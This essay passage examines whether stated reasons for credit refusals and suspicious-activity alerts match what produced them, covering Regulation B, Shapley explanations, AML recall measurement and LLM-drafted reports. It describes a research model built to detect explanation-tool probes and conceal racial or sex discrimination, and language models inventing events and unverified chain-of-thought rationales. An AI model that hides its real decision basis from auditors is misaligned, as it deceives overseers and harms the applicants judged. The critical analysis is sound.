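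A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the sample form that comes with Regulation B. The form has 23 reasons for refusal and one blank space, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A checklist like this encourages lenders to treat giving reasons as a formality, since they can tick the nearest box and send the letter. The circular warned that lenders may not do this if the reason is inaccurate. For example, if a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an acceptable reason, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the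 type of shop or goods.

CFPB examiners then checked whether lenders could back up their reasons. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not validated that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test it, and were still reviewing the lenders' reports on their efforts when it was published.

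This finding bears directly on whether stated reasons match what produced the decision, and SARs offer almost no evidence on that question. It shows that the car lenders didn't know whether their letters were right, nearly fifty years after Congress created the duty, but it doesn't show that the letters were wrong. The CFPB did not publish how many lenders were involved or how many letters they had sent.

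Four months later, on May 12, the CFPB withdrew both circulars and dozens of other guidance documents in a Federal Register notice (2025). It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it planned to reduce its enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final." The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that nowhere in the notice did the CFPB dispute the content of any of the 67 documents.

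The circulars had only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give applicants the reasons they actually used. The CFPB made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026, and these took effect on July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The main changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not affect the notices. However, the federal guidance that explained what the duty means for complex models is no longer in force, and the regulator most likely to check compliance has promised to do less checking. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the law.

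One of the April changes arguably makes accurate reasons more important. Regulation B no longer treats a practice as discriminatory merely because it has worse effects on one group. Anyone alleging discrimination under the rule now has to show something about the lender's intentions, and the real reason for a refusal is much better evidence of those than a plausible substitute.

Another change makes lenders' reasons harder to compare. A 2023 rule would have required lenders to small businesses to send the CFPB data on their reasons for refusing credit. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that the CFPB dropped this requirement in May 2026. Researchers could have used the data to check whether a lender that refused one bakery for "insufficient collateral" had lent to others with no more collateral, which is the kind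 of consistency test Schauer's argument calls for.

Colorado is moving in the other direction. Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that from January 1 banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors.

### Whether the letters help anyone

Congress expected that making lenders explain their decisions would discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. There is little direct evidence that applicants do either. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) mentions analysts who think the notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, but this is opinion, not measurement. Researchers could test this by sending some rejected applicants specific reasons and others vague ones, then comparing how many in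 each group dispute an error or get a loan within two years.

An applicant whose letter cites "number of recent credit inquiries" doesn't learn how many would be acceptable, or whether fixing this problem would be enough. A counterfactual explanation would be more practical because it describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have approved you with two fewer inquiries." Regulation B doesn't require one. Colorado's approach should help people whose data are wrong, but a customer who receives hundreds of correct data points may still not know which of them mattered.

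The duty has probably affected lenders more than applicants. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* also observes that the explanation requirements strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms, even before the CFPB's stricter reading. A lender that expects to have to give its reasons has an incentive to choose a model whose reasons it can identify. This benefit would exist even if no applicant read the letter, but it depends on lenders believing that someone might check the stated reasons.

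### People misreport their reasons too

When a loan officer refuses an application, Regulation B requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors the officer reviewed. But the officer may not know which of those factors decided the matter, and psychologists have good evidence that people often don't.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had influenced them, virtually all denied it.

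Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is closer to a lender's work. Students read a file on a woman who had applied for a job at a crisis centre, then rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied the file between students. In some versions she was attractive, had good grades, or had spilled coffee during an interview. By comparing the groups, the researchers could calculate how much each fact had changed the ratings. They also asked the students how much each fact had influenced them.

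The students were fairly accurate about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence. On the other qualities, their answers bore little relation to the calculated effects. But the answers closely matched those of other people who had not read the file and guessed how such facts would influence someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement often fall back on a general theory of what ought to matter. The theory may be right, as it was for intelligence, so an accurate report doesn't prove that the person observed the cause.

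Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the test was unfair, because each student saw only one version of the file and couldn't make the comparison the researchers made. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't make the reports any more useful, because a loan officer also sees each application only once.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

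Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. When they missed the swap, participants explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details found only in the wrong photograph, such as earrings. There was no real difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how specific, emotional or certain they were. The effect is called choice blindness.

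A snap judgement about a face is easier to forget than a decision about a loan, and people may know their reasons better when they have worked through a file step by step. Still, a fluent and detailed explanation is weak evidence that the speaker has identified the cause, which should worry an examiner who judges SAR narratives by how well they read. Like the participants who judged faces, an analyst has to say what is notable about a selection somebody else made, although the analyst knows that somebody else made it.

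These results also weaken the argument that a bank should prefer human decisions because people can explain them. A model is easier to check in one respect. The researchers had to arrange the stockings themselves to show that the shoppers' reasons were wrong. A bank can run a similar test on a model whenever it likes, through sensitivity analysis, but it can't ask a loan officer to forget an application and reread it with a different address.

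### Two features and one score

A bank with an opaque model would usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Several popular methods, including the SHAP tool that one of the Dutch banks used, start from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. He wanted to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. In a post-hoc explanation, the members are the model's input features and the winnings are the score. The share of feature $i$ is

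$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The term in square brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score when it joins $S$. The fraction in front weights these amounts so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every possible order of adding the features.

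A much simpler model than the one that gave the flooring firm 0.94 might use only two features, whether the customer used many branches (A) and whether the deposits were just under the reporting threshold (B). A customer with neither feature scores 0.02, a customer with only one scores 0.30, and a customer with both scores 0.32. The features overlap as signs of structuring, so when one is present, adding the other raises the score by only 0.02.

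With two features there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.30. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.32. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.02) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32 - 0.30) = 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15$$

B also gets 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.30, which is the difference between a customer with both features and a customer with neither.

Now suppose the system raises an alert at 0.25. An examiner who sees that the branches contributed 0.15 might subtract this from the firm's score of 0.32, get 0.17, and conclude that the firm would not have triggered an alert if it had used a single branch. But the model would still have scored it 0.30. Removing either feature alone lowers the score by only 0.02, so the alert disappears only if both are removed.

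The same shares are also compatible with models that behave very differently:

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Share of each | Fall in score if one goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Each feature adds separately | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only the combination counts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

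An examiner who has only the shares can't tell which of these models the bank is using. The difference matters to anyone looking for errors, because a launderer can evade the system by making all the deposits at one branch if only the combination counts, but not if either feature is enough.

Shapley's formula is right about all of these models. A and B play identical roles, so a fair division has to treat them equally. But a feature's fair share is not a prediction of what would happen if that feature changed. A rejected borrower could easily read it as one and spend a year fixing one of two overlapping problems, only for the lender to refuse again.

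*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a related difficulty with a model of credit card applications. Two of the model's inputs, the numbers of credit inquiries in the past 12 and 24 months, overlap. For one applicant, the method gave the 12-month figure more weight, but the paper warns that this may be an artefact of the correlation between the two. It therefore merges overlapping inputs, and the applicant's final explanation has two factors, the age of their credit and their inquiries.

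Merging overlapping features is a sensible fix. If the bank combined A and B into one feature called "signs of structuring", that feature would get a share of 0.30, and removing it would lower the score by the same amount. But somebody first has to notice the overlap, which is manageable with ten inputs and much harder with the thousand or more that some car lenders used. The number of groups in the formula also doubles with every added feature, so explanation tools usually have to estimate the shares or use shortcuts that work only for certain types of model.

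### Choosing the explanation you prefer

Shapley shares are one of many kinds of post-hoc explanation, and different kinds can explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues documented this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. They also ran six popular methods on several models and datasets. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. Many of the practitioners they asked said they would settle such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

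A lender with five explanations to choose from may well send the one least likely to cause trouble. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanation methods unsuitable when the giver and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. The lender picks the method, its settings and the point of comparison. The applicant usually can't show that the explanation is wrong, because there is no agreed correct one to compare it with.

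The deposit example shows how easy this is. Calculating a Shapley share requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent, and the usual approach is to substitute a comparison customer's value. The calculation above compared the flooring firm with a customer who has neither feature. A bank that would rather not discuss how its model treats branches could instead compare the firm with other cash businesses that also use many branches. Those businesses score 0.30 and the flooring firm scores 0.32, so the size of the deposits gets the whole difference of 0.02 and the branches get a share of zero. Both calculations are correct, and the bank could defend the second by arguing that it should compare similar customers.

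A dishonest developer can deliberately hide a model's real reasons. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how to conceal discrimination from two widely used explanation tools. These tools feed the model artificial variations of a real case, which often don't resemble any real person. Their model detected the artificial cases and used harmless features to decide them, while deciding real cases by race or sex. The tools then often attributed the model's decisions to a harmless feature.

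These papers are several years old, and researchers have since improved many of the tools. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output. If there were an accepted test for it, a lender could validate its explanations as the CFPB wanted, and an examiner could reject those that failed. But the tests also give conflicting results. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three existing measures and show that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

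Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are easy to apply to the deposit example. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when the model is given only the stated reason. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the model is given everything except the stated reason. If the model also has a third feature, a new account, which always raises the score by 0.05, the flooring firm's score rises to 0.37.

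| Stated reason | Score with only this feature | Score with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Many branches | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| New account | 0.07 | 0.32 |

"Many branches" is much the better explanation by sufficiency, because it produces most of the score by itself. "New account" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.05, while removing the branches lowers it by only 0.02. A bank could therefore give either reason and cite a respectable test to support it.

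Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, but that the purpose of the explanation can settle some of them. They apply this to a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in credit notices, and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others unresolved. This seems right, and a regulator could choose tests the same way. If the notice is supposed to tell applicants what to change, the regulator could require a test that changes the stated factors and checks whether the decision changes too. If the regulator only asks lenders to "validate" their explanations, without naming a test, lenders are free to choose one they can pass.

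### What an imperfect explanation is good for

Bordt and colleagues distinguish opposing interests from cooperative ones. A developer looking for a model's faults has no reason to choose a flattering explanation, and may find a rough one very useful.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin gave an early demonstration in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the dogs did not. The model learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten trusted the model and only twelve suggested that it might be relying on snow. After the students saw explanations that marked the parts of each picture behind the prediction, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow.

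This worked partly because snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on misleading signals and checked whether several explanation methods would reveal that reliance. The methods did poorly when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see in the image. A developer therefore can't treat an explanation that shows no problem as proof that the model is sound.

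An explanation that points to a fault is more useful, because the developer can check it. Suppose a tool attributes much of the flooring firm's score to its district. This may be an artefact, but the developer can change the district, and nothing else, on a thousand customer records and run the model again. If the scores change, the model has a fault, even if the tool got the district's exact share of the score wrong. If they don't, district may still overlap with something else, such as the branch a customer uses, and the developer can change both together.

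A bank analyst can also use a rough explanation safely, as long as they treat it only as a lead. If the tool lists "many branches", the analyst can look up the nine deposits and describe them in the narrative. Those deposits justify the report even if the tool was wrong about the model. A rejected loan applicant has only the stated reason, with no account of what else the tool considered and no copy of the model to run again.

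## Could supervisors judge results instead of reasons?

If a bank can choose among several explanations of its model, a supervisor might do better to ignore them and judge the model by how much crime it finds. US policy is moving this way. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank has given law enforcement "highly useful information" under the programme rules that the agency proposed in April.

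### The case for results

Results are harder to fake than written reasons, because a bank can hire a good writer to defend a bad model but can't easily fake the arrest of a money launderer. Results can also be convincing when nobody knows what produced them. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without understanding how they worked, because anyone could see that patients slept through their operations.

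A strict duty to explain may also let criminals escape detection. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* points out that a rule typically covers one kind of behaviour, such as cash use. Such rules work poorly against a VAT carousel, a tax fraud in which companies trade goods in a circle across borders, because it produces many signs that mean little individually. A learned model can combine these signs. If nobody can explain the model that works best, a supervisor who forbids it will make banks' files clearer but let more fraud go undetected.

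The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, similarly suggests in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crime the bank would otherwise miss.

Staff time also matters. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, a 2021 paper, cites estimates that 95% to 98% of the alerts from rule-based systems are false. The Wolfsberg Group complains that several teams in a bank check the same model in similar ways, so a model for a new risk takes months to introduce instead of weeks. The group's members would benefit from lighter oversight, but the complaint is plausible, and criminals can change their methods before the new model is in use.

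Both industry bodies still expect banks to explain their models to supervisors and to tell analysts why a customer triggered an alert. But they want supervisors to give more weight to how well a model performs, which means somebody has to measure its performance.

### The 600 that nobody sees

Suppose a bank processes 10 million transactions in a month, and 1,000 of them are laundering. Its model flags 5,000 transactions, of which 400 are laundering.

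| | Laundering | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,600 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 9,994,400 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are laundering, here 400 out of 5,000, or 8%. Recall is the share of laundering that the model flags, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. A supervisor who wants less laundering cares most about recall, but the bank can observe only precision, because its analysts investigate only the flagged transactions in the top row of the table. Even measuring precision accurately requires them to judge every alert correctly.

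The bank could try to estimate the 600 by reviewing a random sample of the transactions that the model did not flag. If it reviews 2,000, the chance that it finds no laundering at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{600}{9{,}995{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.89$$

So the bank will probably find nothing, and may conclude that its model misses nothing. If it finds one case, scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of about 5,000 missed transactions and a recall of 7%. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to the truth. Even if the model had missed 15,000 laundering transactions, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them.

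The bank would have to review about 16,700 transactions to expect to find one case of laundering. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, it would need to find nearly 100 cases, which would take around 1.6 million reviews. That is over 300 times the number of alerts it investigates in the month. The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one honest transaction in 1,000 to be laundering, the 16,700 reviews would produce about 17 false finds for each real one.

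Banks do report figures for recall, but these usually count only the suspicious activity the bank knows about. The Wolfsberg Group defines recall as the share of "all known instances of suspicious activity" that a model identifies. If the bank in the example learned of only 20 of its 600 misses, its recall by this definition would be 400 out of 420, or 95%.

### Ways to look for the misses

A bank will find more misses if it reviews transactions where they are likely, such as those just under the alert threshold, which banks call below-the-line testing. Suppose that 150 of the 600 missed transactions are among the 20,000 with the next-highest scores. A sample of 2,000 from this group would find about 15, which might persuade the bank to lower its threshold. The other 450 are scattered among nearly 10 million low-scoring transactions, where a sample of the same size would probably find none.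 The test can therefore show that a threshold is too high, but it is unlikely to reveal a type of laundering that the model doesn't recognise at all.

The Dutch Banking Association also notes that samples tend to be small because analysts have little time to spare, and that analysts often do a shortened review without contacting the customer. A shortened review of the flooring firm would have missed the owner's vague answer about "several jobs" and the lack of invoices.

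Even so, below-the-line testing can reveal a serious problem. On October 13, 2026, US agencies announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for AML and sanctions violations. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's validation reports had repeatedly warned that activity below its thresholds was producing SARs. For years the bank did too little about these warnings. When it lowered the thresholds, it expected to double its investigations and need about 750 more staff. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) says that the bank had not filed SARs on 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity, partly because its systems did not create cases and partly because it had too few investigators.

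A supervisor could also plant cases with known answers, much as airport inspectors carry fake weapons through security. If a tester adds 100 invented launderers to a bank's data and the model flags 70, its recall on those cases is 70%. This could expose a gap like TD Bank's if the tester enters the payments at the start of the system rather than feeding them directly to the model. But planted cases contain only the tricks that the tester thought of. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) describes simulators with this limit, which let researchers inject "hypothesized" laundering patterns. The paper instead bases its artificial data on real alerts from a Danish bank. That makes the data more realistic, but they can only resemble activity that a bank's systems already flag.

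Synthetic data let researchers count the laundering a model misses as well as its correct and false alerts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested a learned model on 1.43 million artificial transactions. The model raised 72 alerts, and 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. It missed 1,633 other laundering transactions, so its recall was under 4%. Simple rules caught 525 but raised about 150,000 alerts. The rules weren't necessarily better, since the model would have caught more with a lower threshold and few banks would want to review 150,000 alerts. But a real bank using this model would have seen that 64 of the 72 alerts were correct without seeing any of the 1,633 misses.

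Running the old and new systems side by side gives a bank some real misses to study. Suppose the old system in the example found 300 laundering transactions and the new one finds 400, including 200 that the old one also found. The bank now knows of 100 cases that the new system missed. The new system's recall is still 40%, but estimating it from the old system's cases, of which the new one found 200 out of 300, would give about 67%. That estimate is too high because both systems are good at finding the same obvious cases.

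Banks would rather not run old and new systems in parallel for long. The Wolfsberg Group calls parallel runs an artefact of less advanced testing, and the Dutch Banking Association rejects a "no SAR left behind" standard as unrealistic. They are right that a new system can miss 100 cases the old one caught and still be an improvement if it catches 200 others. But without a parallel run, the bank won't know which 100 it missed, and they could all be human trafficking cases.

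Law enforcement can tell a bank about criminals it never reported. If the police ask about 50 customers and the bank had already flagged only ten of them, something is probably wrong with its monitoring. Legal 500 advises banks to treat a high share of cases triggered by outsiders as a warning. This evidence is independent of the bank's analysts, but it isn't a fair sample of launderers, because the police find many suspects by reading SARs. It can also arrive years late. If agencies recorded which SARs they used, feedback on them would improve the bank's estimate of its precision, but it wouldn't help the bank estimate how many launderers it missed.

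Supervisors can also order a lookback, a fresh review of old transactions. In August 2026, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services and required it to carry out a lookback, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). A lookback benefits from hindsight, but in a case like this it happens after the damage has been done.

### What banks have reported

*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) described the published research on AML models trained on data as "relatively small and fragmented". The best-known results come from HSBC, which developed a model with Google and piloted it in 2021. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, HSBC claims that it now finds "two to four times more financial crime" with 60% fewer false positives.

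HSBC measured these results itself, and accounts describe them differently. The vendor's product page, Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*, calls the same gain "confirmed suspicious activity". *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) quotes HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, who told a conference that the bank had found more than twice as many SARs as with its old rules. SARs record suspicions, so twice as many SARs does not necessarily mean twice as much crime was found. The model may well be much better than the rules, but analysts might also file more readily on alerts from an expensive new system, and either would increase the number of reports. The Hong Kong regulator's unnamed "global bank" gave the same figures, so that may be the same result.

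A Norwegian test is smaller but much easier to assess. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that researchers built with DNB, Norway's largest bank (not the Dutch central bank, which has the same initials). They trained it on transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. The bank's staff had checked about half of these after an alert and reported 147 to the authorities. The other half were random transactions that nobody had investigated.

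The model ranked the transactions by how likely the bank was to report them. Staff working down this ranking would have found 95% of the reported transactions after checking 36% fewer transactions than under the old system, or 80% after checking 51% fewer. This is good evidence that the model could save work.

The test could not have shown whether the model catches more criminals than the old rules, because all 147 reports had begun with an alert from those rules. By this measure, the old system had missed nothing. If one of the random transactions was laundering and the model ranked it highly, the test counted that as a mistake.

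### How a model learns the bank's habits

Jullum and colleagues defend training their model to predict suspicion rather than guilt, because a bank's duty is to report suspicion. That makes sense for a bank that wants to meet this duty with less work, but it creates a problem for a supervisor because the bank's past decisions become both the model's training data and the standard for judging it.

Google's product works similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, the bank records whether each investigation led to a SAR or to the bank dropping the customer. If neither happened, the software treats the investigation as not having found enough risk to justify either step. Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* says the model's accuracy and coverage depend on the quality of these records.

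Suppose two districts have 100 launderers each. The bank's analysts, who are quicker to suspect people from the first district, reported 60 launderers there and 20 in the second. A model that copies the analysts perfectly finds the same 80, so its recall measured against past reports is 100%. A second model finds half the launderers in each district, whether or not the analysts reported them. It finds 100 launderers, but only 40 of the 80 the analysts reported, so its measured recall is 50%. A test on old data counts the other 60 as false alarms.

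The bank would probably choose the first model. Most of next year's alerts and reports would then come from the first district, and the bank would use them to train the next model.

A model can also learn a lot from the alerts that analysts dismissed, including the ones they dismissed wrongly. When Jullum and colleagues left dismissed alerts out of the training data, staff would have had to check 37% of the test transactions to find 95% of the reports, compared with 32% when those alerts were included.

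The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to review their old SARs and identify the defensive ones, so that models can learn from better examples. This could help, though each bank would be deciding which of its own reports were good. Investigating a few customers for reasons other than a high score would provide new information, and Google Cloud has a category for such "exploratory" alerts. But they cost money and most turn up nothing suspicious, so a bank judged on its precision has a reason to avoid them.

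### What should count as a result?

A supervisor also has to choose what to count, and banks will adapt to that choice. They can use any of the strategies below without catching more criminals.

| Measure | How a bank could improve its figures |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | Report more honest customers |
| Share of alerts that lead to a report | Raise alerts only for obvious cases |
| Investigators' use of reports | Report people the police have already asked about |
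| Convictions | Concentrate on crimes that are easy to prove |
| Crime prevented | Close risky customers' accounts and count each one as a success |

The measures further down are closer to what the public wants, but they are slower or harder to observe. Nobody can count crimes that did not happen, and a launderer who loses one account may open another elsewhere.

Judging banks by whether investigators use their reports looks like the best compromise, and it is close to what FinCEN proposes. But a bank can do well on this measure by reporting customers who are already under investigation. Those reports are quite likely to be useful, even though the bank detected nothing. Legal 500 notes that Bank of America's risk ratings for customers tracked subpoenas rather than the bank's own assessment.

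Low figures are also ambiguous, because a bank with few criminals among its customers has little to report. FinCEN's proposal allows for banks with low-risk customers, according to K2 Integrity (2026). But to make the right allowance, a supervisor would need to know how much laundering there was to find.

Good overall results can also hide a failure to detect one type of crime. The Dutch Banking Association therefore recommends measuring results separately for each type. One of its methods uses Shapley shares to link each alert to a type of crime. If a model gives a customer a high score mainly because of cash deposits, the alert counts largely towards structuring. A supervisor who judges results to avoid unreliable explanations may therefore still depend on those explanations.

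### Where results are enough, and where they need reasons

Supervisors can judge a system by its results instead of its reasons when outcomes are known for the cases it passed over as well as those it picked. Card fraud comes close to meeting this condition because cardholders tend to report payments they didn't make, whether or not the bank flagged them, so a supervisor can judge a card-fraud model largely by fraud losses. Lending meets it only partly, since a lender learns which borrowers default but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

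Some AML decisions also meet this standard. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tested a model for automatically closing the lowest-scoring alerts from its rules, while a dedicated team checked the closures. Suppose such a model closes 3,000 alerts, including 30 that analysts would have reported. Checking a random sample of 500 will find about five of the 30. The bank then doesn't need an explanation of each closure to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable. Sampling works here because the misses are one in 100 instead of one in 16,700. However, it measures only agreement with the analysts and doesn't cover customers whom the rules never flagged.

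When a model searches all of a bank's customers, reasons can help an examiner decide where to test. If the design records show that the model has no information about cheques, the examiner can review 2,000 customers who use a lot of them. If one in 100 of these customers is laundering money, the review should find about 20 launderers, whereas a random sample would probably find none.

Tests can also expose a bad reason, even a well-written one. If a bank says that its model detects structuring, a tester can plant 50 test customers who structure their deposits in different ways. If the model misses everyone who uses a single branch, the bank's description was wrong or incomplete.

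Supervisors sometimes also need an explanation to interpret results. A fall in alerts might mean that a bank has a better model or that it wanted to pay fewer analysts, and supervisors can't tell which from the alert figures alone. In 2021, Bank of America changed its model's settings, which lowered its risk weights overall. According to Legal 500, the bank framed the change around "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of SARs.

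## Can an AI system's own account of its decision be relied on?

Banks can now automate the explanations too. A tool such as SHAP gives an analyst a list of numbers, which a language model can turn into a page of confident English. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes using such models to draft suspicious activity reports (SARs) as a growing area of research, and mentions designs that feed SHAP values straight into the report. If the model turns a feature's share of the score into the sentence "using four branches triggered the alert," the reader won't see how weak the basis for that claim is.

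An AI system's account of its decision can misstate the facts of the case, or it can state them correctly but misstate what led to the decision. Two systems that researchers described in 2025 guard mainly against the first error.

### Two systems that write the report

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts the narratives in suspicious activity reports (SARs). It cites a FinCEN estimate that the last stages of preparing a SAR take 25 to 315 minutes, so automation could save a lot of time. The researchers first gave raw case data to general-purpose language models of the time, such as GPT-4. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the drafts were unreliable, and the models invented events and conversations even when told not to add anything. Checking the drafts took all the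 time the models had saved.

Naik and colleagues therefore divided the work among several AI agents. One estimates the type of crime, others look for signs such as unusual locations or rapid payments, one searches news and sanctions lists, and one writes the narrative. Another agent checks the draft before a human investigator edits it.

The factual checks are sensible. Software compares the amounts, dates and names in a draft with the case data, and the risks it mentions with what the other agents found. If a draft reported a tenth cash deposit that the flooring firm never made, this check should catch it. For the body of the narrative, a second language model scores how closely the draft's meaning matches a narrative written by an investigator. This helps find omissions, but a reason that matched the investigator's would get full marks even if it had nothing to do with why the system flagged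 the customer.

Six investigators at a financial technology company also rated the drafts. Naik and colleagues report that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved around 61% of investigators' time. The 61% is the investigators' average efficiency rating for the system, 3.06 out of 5, converted to a percentage, so it is not a measurement of time. If all six had given the lowest possible score, the same method would have produced a saving of 20%. The "perfect accuracy" the paper claims for detecting unusual locations is also an average rating, in this case 5 out of 5.

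The narrative agent also writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer, and the agents attach confidence scores to their conclusions. Naik and colleagues say this makes the system more transparent, but they report no test of whether the chain of thought matches the process that produced the draft.

Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, went further and automated most of the process, from checking new customers to drafting the report. They built their prototype with a Danish start-up and tried it on trades in digital tokens linked to video games. In their sample report, the system had flagged a buyer's account for being new. The report gives that reason, then adds better grounds that the system found after flagging the account. The buyer and one seller had traded back and forth for 30 days at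 around $60 to $65 a time. This may be a sign of sham trading, and an investigator could look up the trades.

Written rules calculate the risk scores in this prototype, so its log can show which rule fired. The log also stores a rationale for each decision an agent makes. When a language model made the decision, the log proves only that the model wrote the rationale.

Compliance staff evaluated the prototype by working through cases and comparing its reports with the Danish authorities' template for a good report. They found the reports useful. Axelsen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the system in a larger operation and that the regulator had not formally accepted it. Comparing a report with the template shows whether it contains what officials like to see. To find out whether the stated facts affected the decision, someone would have to change those facts and run the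 case again.

### When a reason costs almost nothing

Axelsen and colleagues compare an industry average of about two hours per report with less than a minute for their prototype. They imagine a small games company with 450,000 alerts a year. Handling these at two hours each would take more than 480 full-time staff, while the language model would cost about $600 a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per alert. The figures are illustrative, and the company would still need several people to supervise the system. But if staff time per report fell this far, the bank in the earlier "crying wolf" example would start reporting everyone once the fine passed about one dollar.

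A reader can also infer less from a report when reports take little effort to write. When a narrative took hours, a long and careful one showed that somebody at the bank had thought the case worth the time. A language model will write three polished pages about the flooring firm or the corner shop with equal ease. Difficulty in writing can also expose a weak case, as when a judge finds that a judgment "won't write," but a model rarely has that difficulty. It would probably write an equally good note for closing the same alert.

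Examiners can no longer rely on repeated wording to find alerts that a bank closed without a real reason, because a language model can phrase the same empty reason in many different ways.

Facts from outside the file still take work to gather. The model's narrative can't include the fact that the flooring firm's owner said "several jobs" and produced no invoices unless someone asked the owner. Readers of machine-written narratives would therefore do well to ignore the style and look for signs that a person made a call, requested a document or visited a branch.

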